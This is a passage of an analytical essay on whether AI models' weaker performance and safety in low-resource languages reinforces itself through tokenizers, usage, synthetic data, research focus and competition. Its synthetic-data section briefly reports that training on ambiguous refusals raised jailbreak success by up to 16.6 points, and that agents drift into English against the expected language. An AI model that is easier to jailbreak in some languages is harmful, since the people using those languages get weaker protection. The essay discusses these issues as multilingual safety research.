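A defender of the comparison can reply that shared tools, reused weights and common benchmarks act like a standard even though nobody has to follow them. Alqahtani and colleagues call BPE the de facto standard and give practical reasons for keeping an existing vocabulary, including compatibility with deployed systems and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In one common form of distillation, the small model learns to match the larger one's score for every possible next token, so both need the same vocabulary. They also point out that adapting a tokenizer is a one-time expense,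 while a bad one makes every later request slower and more expensive. But the developer pays for the adaptation, while users often bear much of the later delay and expense.

Benchmarks can have a similar effect. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) takes published harmlessness scores for four early models in ten languages and reports each model's lowest score alongside its average. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2 and scored at least 70.1 in every language. If developers compete on the average, they gain only one point from a ten-point improvement in Bengali.

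This reply is convincing for small developers, who mostly start from someone else's model, but much less so for companies that pretrain their own, since several have changed their vocabularies without waiting for others to do so. Whether the disadvantage lasts therefore depends less on how closely tokenizers resemble ASCII than on whether feedback loops exist and how strong they are.

### How strong a loop has to be

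Suppose that d_t is a language's disadvantage in model generation t. Developers' repairs remove a share r of it before the next generation, while feedback adds back a share f. Then

d_(t+1) = (1 − r + f) × d_t.

The disadvantage grows only if feedback adds more to it in each generation (f) than repairs remove (r). With invented figures of r = 0.3 and f = 0.1, about a third of the disadvantage is left after five generations, compared with 17% without feedback. Feedback roughly doubles what remains, but the disadvantage still shrinks. If repairs remove only 5% per generation, the same feedback makes the disadvantage 28% larger after five generations. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to show lock-in, although even a weak loop can cause it if nobody is working to reduce a language's disadvantage.

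### Users who switch to English

The most familiar feedback loop starts when people stop using their own language with AI. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the creole Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Of these students, 74% preferred the creole with their families, but 67% preferred English with AI. In test conversations, an average of 15% of messages were in the creole or Spanish when the subject was university life and 24% when it was local food and culture, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

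Poor support for the creole cannot fully explain the preference for English. Most of the students preferred Dutch at university but still chose English with AI, even though models handle Dutch well. Habits from other software probably matter too. The chatbot also opened in English, so the students may have used more English than they would have chosen themselves.

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's data to look for an effect of language on the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 that share was 9.9% in countries where the main language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere. After allowing for income, electricity, internet access and age, they estimated the effect of language at 2.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.8), roughly a fifth of the raw difference. Two of their three alternative methods gave intervals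 that just included zero.

The researchers' classification of countries is also rough. They count Nigeria and Kenya as high-resource, apparently because English is an official language in both. They count Indonesia as low-resource, although they list Indonesian among languages with a moderate amount of text. These errors probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

The estimates show no clear sign that the gap is growing. Between 2024 and 2025 the estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. One year is too short to rule out that the disadvantage reinforces itself slowly, but the result gives no evidence that it does so quickly.

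### From fewer users to worse models

For the disadvantage to reinforce itself, having fewer users who speak a language must also make the next generation of models worse in that language. This is still conjecture. InstructGPT's prompts did come from existing customers, but Misra and colleagues did not measure how a language's share of conversations affects later models. Only the AI companies have the records to measure this.

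South Korea is evidence against a strict version of this loop, because OpenAI improved its models' Korean after a bad start. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a Korean university entrance test, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Câmara measured OpenAI's token premium for Korean at 2.43 with its 2023 vocabulary and 1.36 with the next. AI use in South Korea then rose by more than 80% between October 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with 35% worldwide.

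AI models' improvement in Korean was only one cause of that growth. Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. South Korea is rich and Korean has plenty of digital text, so its experience is weak evidence of what will happen with Hausa or Khmer.

### Text that models write

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, which could pass a preference for English from one generation to the next. Two studies have measured the preference itself. *Language Matters* (2025) found that two of Alibaba's larger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, consistently reasoned in English when the question was in another language, though they gave the final answer in the question's language. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in many languages, examined 2,000 sessions in which an agent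 had switched out of the expected language. English accounted for 91% of the switches, often in short remarks such as saying that the agent would check the weather. Because the sample included only sessions with a switch, this figure doesn't measure how often agents switch.

Whether these habits build up over generations of models is unproven. *BabelArena* suggests training data as the source of the English remarks but leaves the question open. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence that flaws can pass between models. Researchers trained open multilingual models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, and ambiguous refusals in the data raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points. Removing those refusals reduced the damage, so developers can weaken this loop by filtering synthetic data.

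However, filtering needs a judge that works in the language. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models are right only 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than guessing. If that is generally true, automatic filtering would not help these languages. But this is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it attributes a GPT-5 result to a 2024 study, although GPT-5 came out in 2025. The figure needs to be confirmed on current models.

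Bad machine translations may create another loop. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) recounts how people who want to help a small language publish machine-translated pages without knowing the language well enough to correct them. The pages stay online, and developers collect them as training text. This certainly happens, but Global Voices gives no figures for its effect on later models. The risk should be greatest where there is little genuine text, because a thousand bad pages might be a negligible share of the Spanish text online but a large part of everything online in a small language. Newer models translate better, which should reduce the errors in new pages but doesn't correct the old ones.

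### Research and tests in English

Researchers have measured the concentration of safety research on English more directly than any of the loops above. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main family of language technology conferences and kept those about language model safety. The last two columns of this table come from their counts.

| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Difference | Others' share |
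|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the gap is growing, which is true of the number of papers, but the share of papers that cover other languages shows no decline. English kept a very large lead as the field grew, without crowding out other languages. Even Chinese, in second place, gets only about a tenth as much attention as English.

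The disadvantage could plausibly reinforce itself, because every English dataset makes the next English paper easier to write. Habit may also contribute, since half of the English-only papers never name the language they studied. Papers on a single language other than English were also more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops (25% against 17%). The main conferences may judge them more harshly, or their authors may prefer workshops. The review ends in 2024 and covers only one family of conferences, so it could miss a more recent change.

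Lucas and colleagues found a stronger focus on English in a separate review. Of 207 safety studies, 189 were wholly or mainly about English. They searched only for publications in English, so they will have missed some work on other languages.

Companies' safety work shows the same concentration. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty had broad multilingual support, but only five reported multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, acknowledges that safety training rarely happens outside English and that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. Developers who don't test a language may not know that their model needs fixing in it. According to UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All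 Languages*, most low-resource languages still cannot be tested systematically, because models don't yet understand them well enough for the answers to mean anything.

### Competition for users

AI companies want customers everywhere, and this is the strongest force against these loops. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. South Korea leads with 43%. The list also includes Mongolia (32%), Laos (31%) and Cambodia (25%), all three of which Misra and colleagues class as low-resource-language countries. This growth would be surprising if a loop were driving speakers of such languages away from AI, though some of them may be using it in English.

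Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose from 22.9% to 27.5% in the richer countries Microsoft calls the Global North, and from 13.1% to 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's figures and a summary by Digital Today. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.79. Electricity, internet access and skills explain much of the gap, so it is weak evidence about the effect of language.

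#### What Chinese vocabularies offer other languages

Chinese laboratories have shown that competition can completely reverse a disadvantage, but a vocabulary that works well for Chinese doesn't necessarily work well for other languages. The token premiums in this table come from Câmara.

| Language | OpenAI 2023 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | OpenAI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
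| Hindi | 5.41 | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| Igbo | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.75 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

Qwen's low figure for Amharic is an exception. For Swahili, Hausa and Igbo, both Chinese vocabularies are almost as inefficient as OpenAI's from 2023. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek is used two to four times as much in Africa as in other regions. Its chatbot is free, and Huawei has helped to promote it. People there are choosing a model for its price and availability, and many of them get a vocabulary that serves their languages worse than OpenAI's newer one. This doesn't cost them money, but replies are slower and less text fits in the context window. Competition between models helps a language only to the extent that its speakers can notice these differences and choose a model accordingly.

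### National models, public money and translation

Most national models keep the vocabulary of the model they started from, but some developers have changed it. Alqahtani and colleagues cite an Arabic project that expanded Llama 2's vocabulary from 32,000 to 61,000 tokens. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Tibetan dataset for every stage of training, from pretraining to safety. But these efforts don't reach all regions equally, and African languages still have especially few safety tests.

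Public support is growing, at least in declarations. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for stronger multilingual models and tests in under-represented languages. Recognition alone does not fund translation, and it is too early to say what the commitments have changed. In *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, Olofsson (2026) objects that adding data to a training set is different from including the people who speak the language. That is a fair criticism of who makes the decisions, but added data can still lower a token premium or prevent a harmful answer.

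Translation is the easiest way to offset the disadvantage. According to Bush and colleagues, major translation systems added Papiamento in 2022 and Papiamentu in 2024, so a speaker of either can now write a request in the creole, translate it into English and translate the answer back. A model that reasons in English and replies in Korean does something similar internally.

Like other converters, translation can also prolong the disadvantage. If people translate their requests before sending them, the AI company receives only the English version, which strengthens the usage loop. A company that translates the requests itself receives the original text and can learn from it. Errors remain in both cases and are likely to be worst in the languages that most need the help.

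### A large language and a small one

Bengali has more than 200 million speakers, and Papiamentu and Papiamento together have roughly 300,000. The estimates for repairing safety in one language ranged from about $22,000 to $311,000, depending on how much of the work people do. At the higher figure, the repair costs about a sixth of a cent per Bengali speaker and just over a dollar per Papiamentu or Papiamento speaker.

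Suppose, with invented figures, that a repair is worth 10 cents per speaker to the developer and another $2 to each speaker. For Bengali, the developer gains $20 million and should make the repair even at the higher cost. For the creole, the developer gains $30,000 and the total benefit is $630,000. If the repair costs $311,000, the result is harmful lock-in, because the total benefit exceeds the cost but the only company that can make the repair would lose money on it. If it costs $22,000, the developer would still profit, so the result is only a delay. Cheaper methods can therefore turn lock-in into delay, provided that they work in a language with two spelling systems and little text to train a translator on.

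Lucas and colleagues make the same point about incentives more generally, arguing that developers "will rationally underinvest in the long tail" of languages unless somebody requires them to do otherwise. Curaçao's government could pay for data and tests and publish them for any developer to use, but it can't change a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. A small language may also benefit from work on related languages. Bush and colleagues cite research in which adding text in other languages helped a low-resource language about as much as adding up to a third more text in the language itself. Languages with similar grammar helped more.

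Speakers of the creole can usually fall back on Spanish, Dutch or English, which limits the harm to them but also gives developers less reason to act. Many Bengali speakers have no such fallback, though their numbers make them an attractive market. People who speak only a small language are worst off. Lucas and colleagues note that some communities may also not want companies to collect their language without consent or a share of the benefits. In that case, a lasting gap could partly reflect the communities' own choice.

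### What several model generations could show

Most of these loops are still conjecture because the evidence covers only a year or two, or only one step in a loop. Observations over several generations of models could distinguish between the loops.

| Proposed loop | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch to English | People use a language less after each generation that serves it badly | People return to the language soon after models improve in it |
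| Less usage data | Of two languages with equal web text, the one with fewer conversations improves more slowly | Both improve at the same rate |
| Synthetic data | Models trained on more machine-written text slip into English more often | Slips become rarer as the share of such text rises |
| Bad translations online | Quality stalls as translated pages spread, and recovers when developers remove them | Removing the pages makes no difference |
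| English-centred research | Other languages' share of papers and tests falls | Their share rises for several years |
| Shared tools | New models keep old vocabularies when better ones are freely available | Most developers switch within a generation or two |

If people keep using English long after models have become good in their own language, habit would explain this better than model quality would, just as it may explain the use of Latin domain names in Russia.

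These comparisons need tests that stay difficult. GPT-5's perfect score in Korean shows great progress, but that test can no longer show whether the model is still better in English. The comparisons also need results for each language, because an average over 14 languages can rise for years while the worst of them does not improve.
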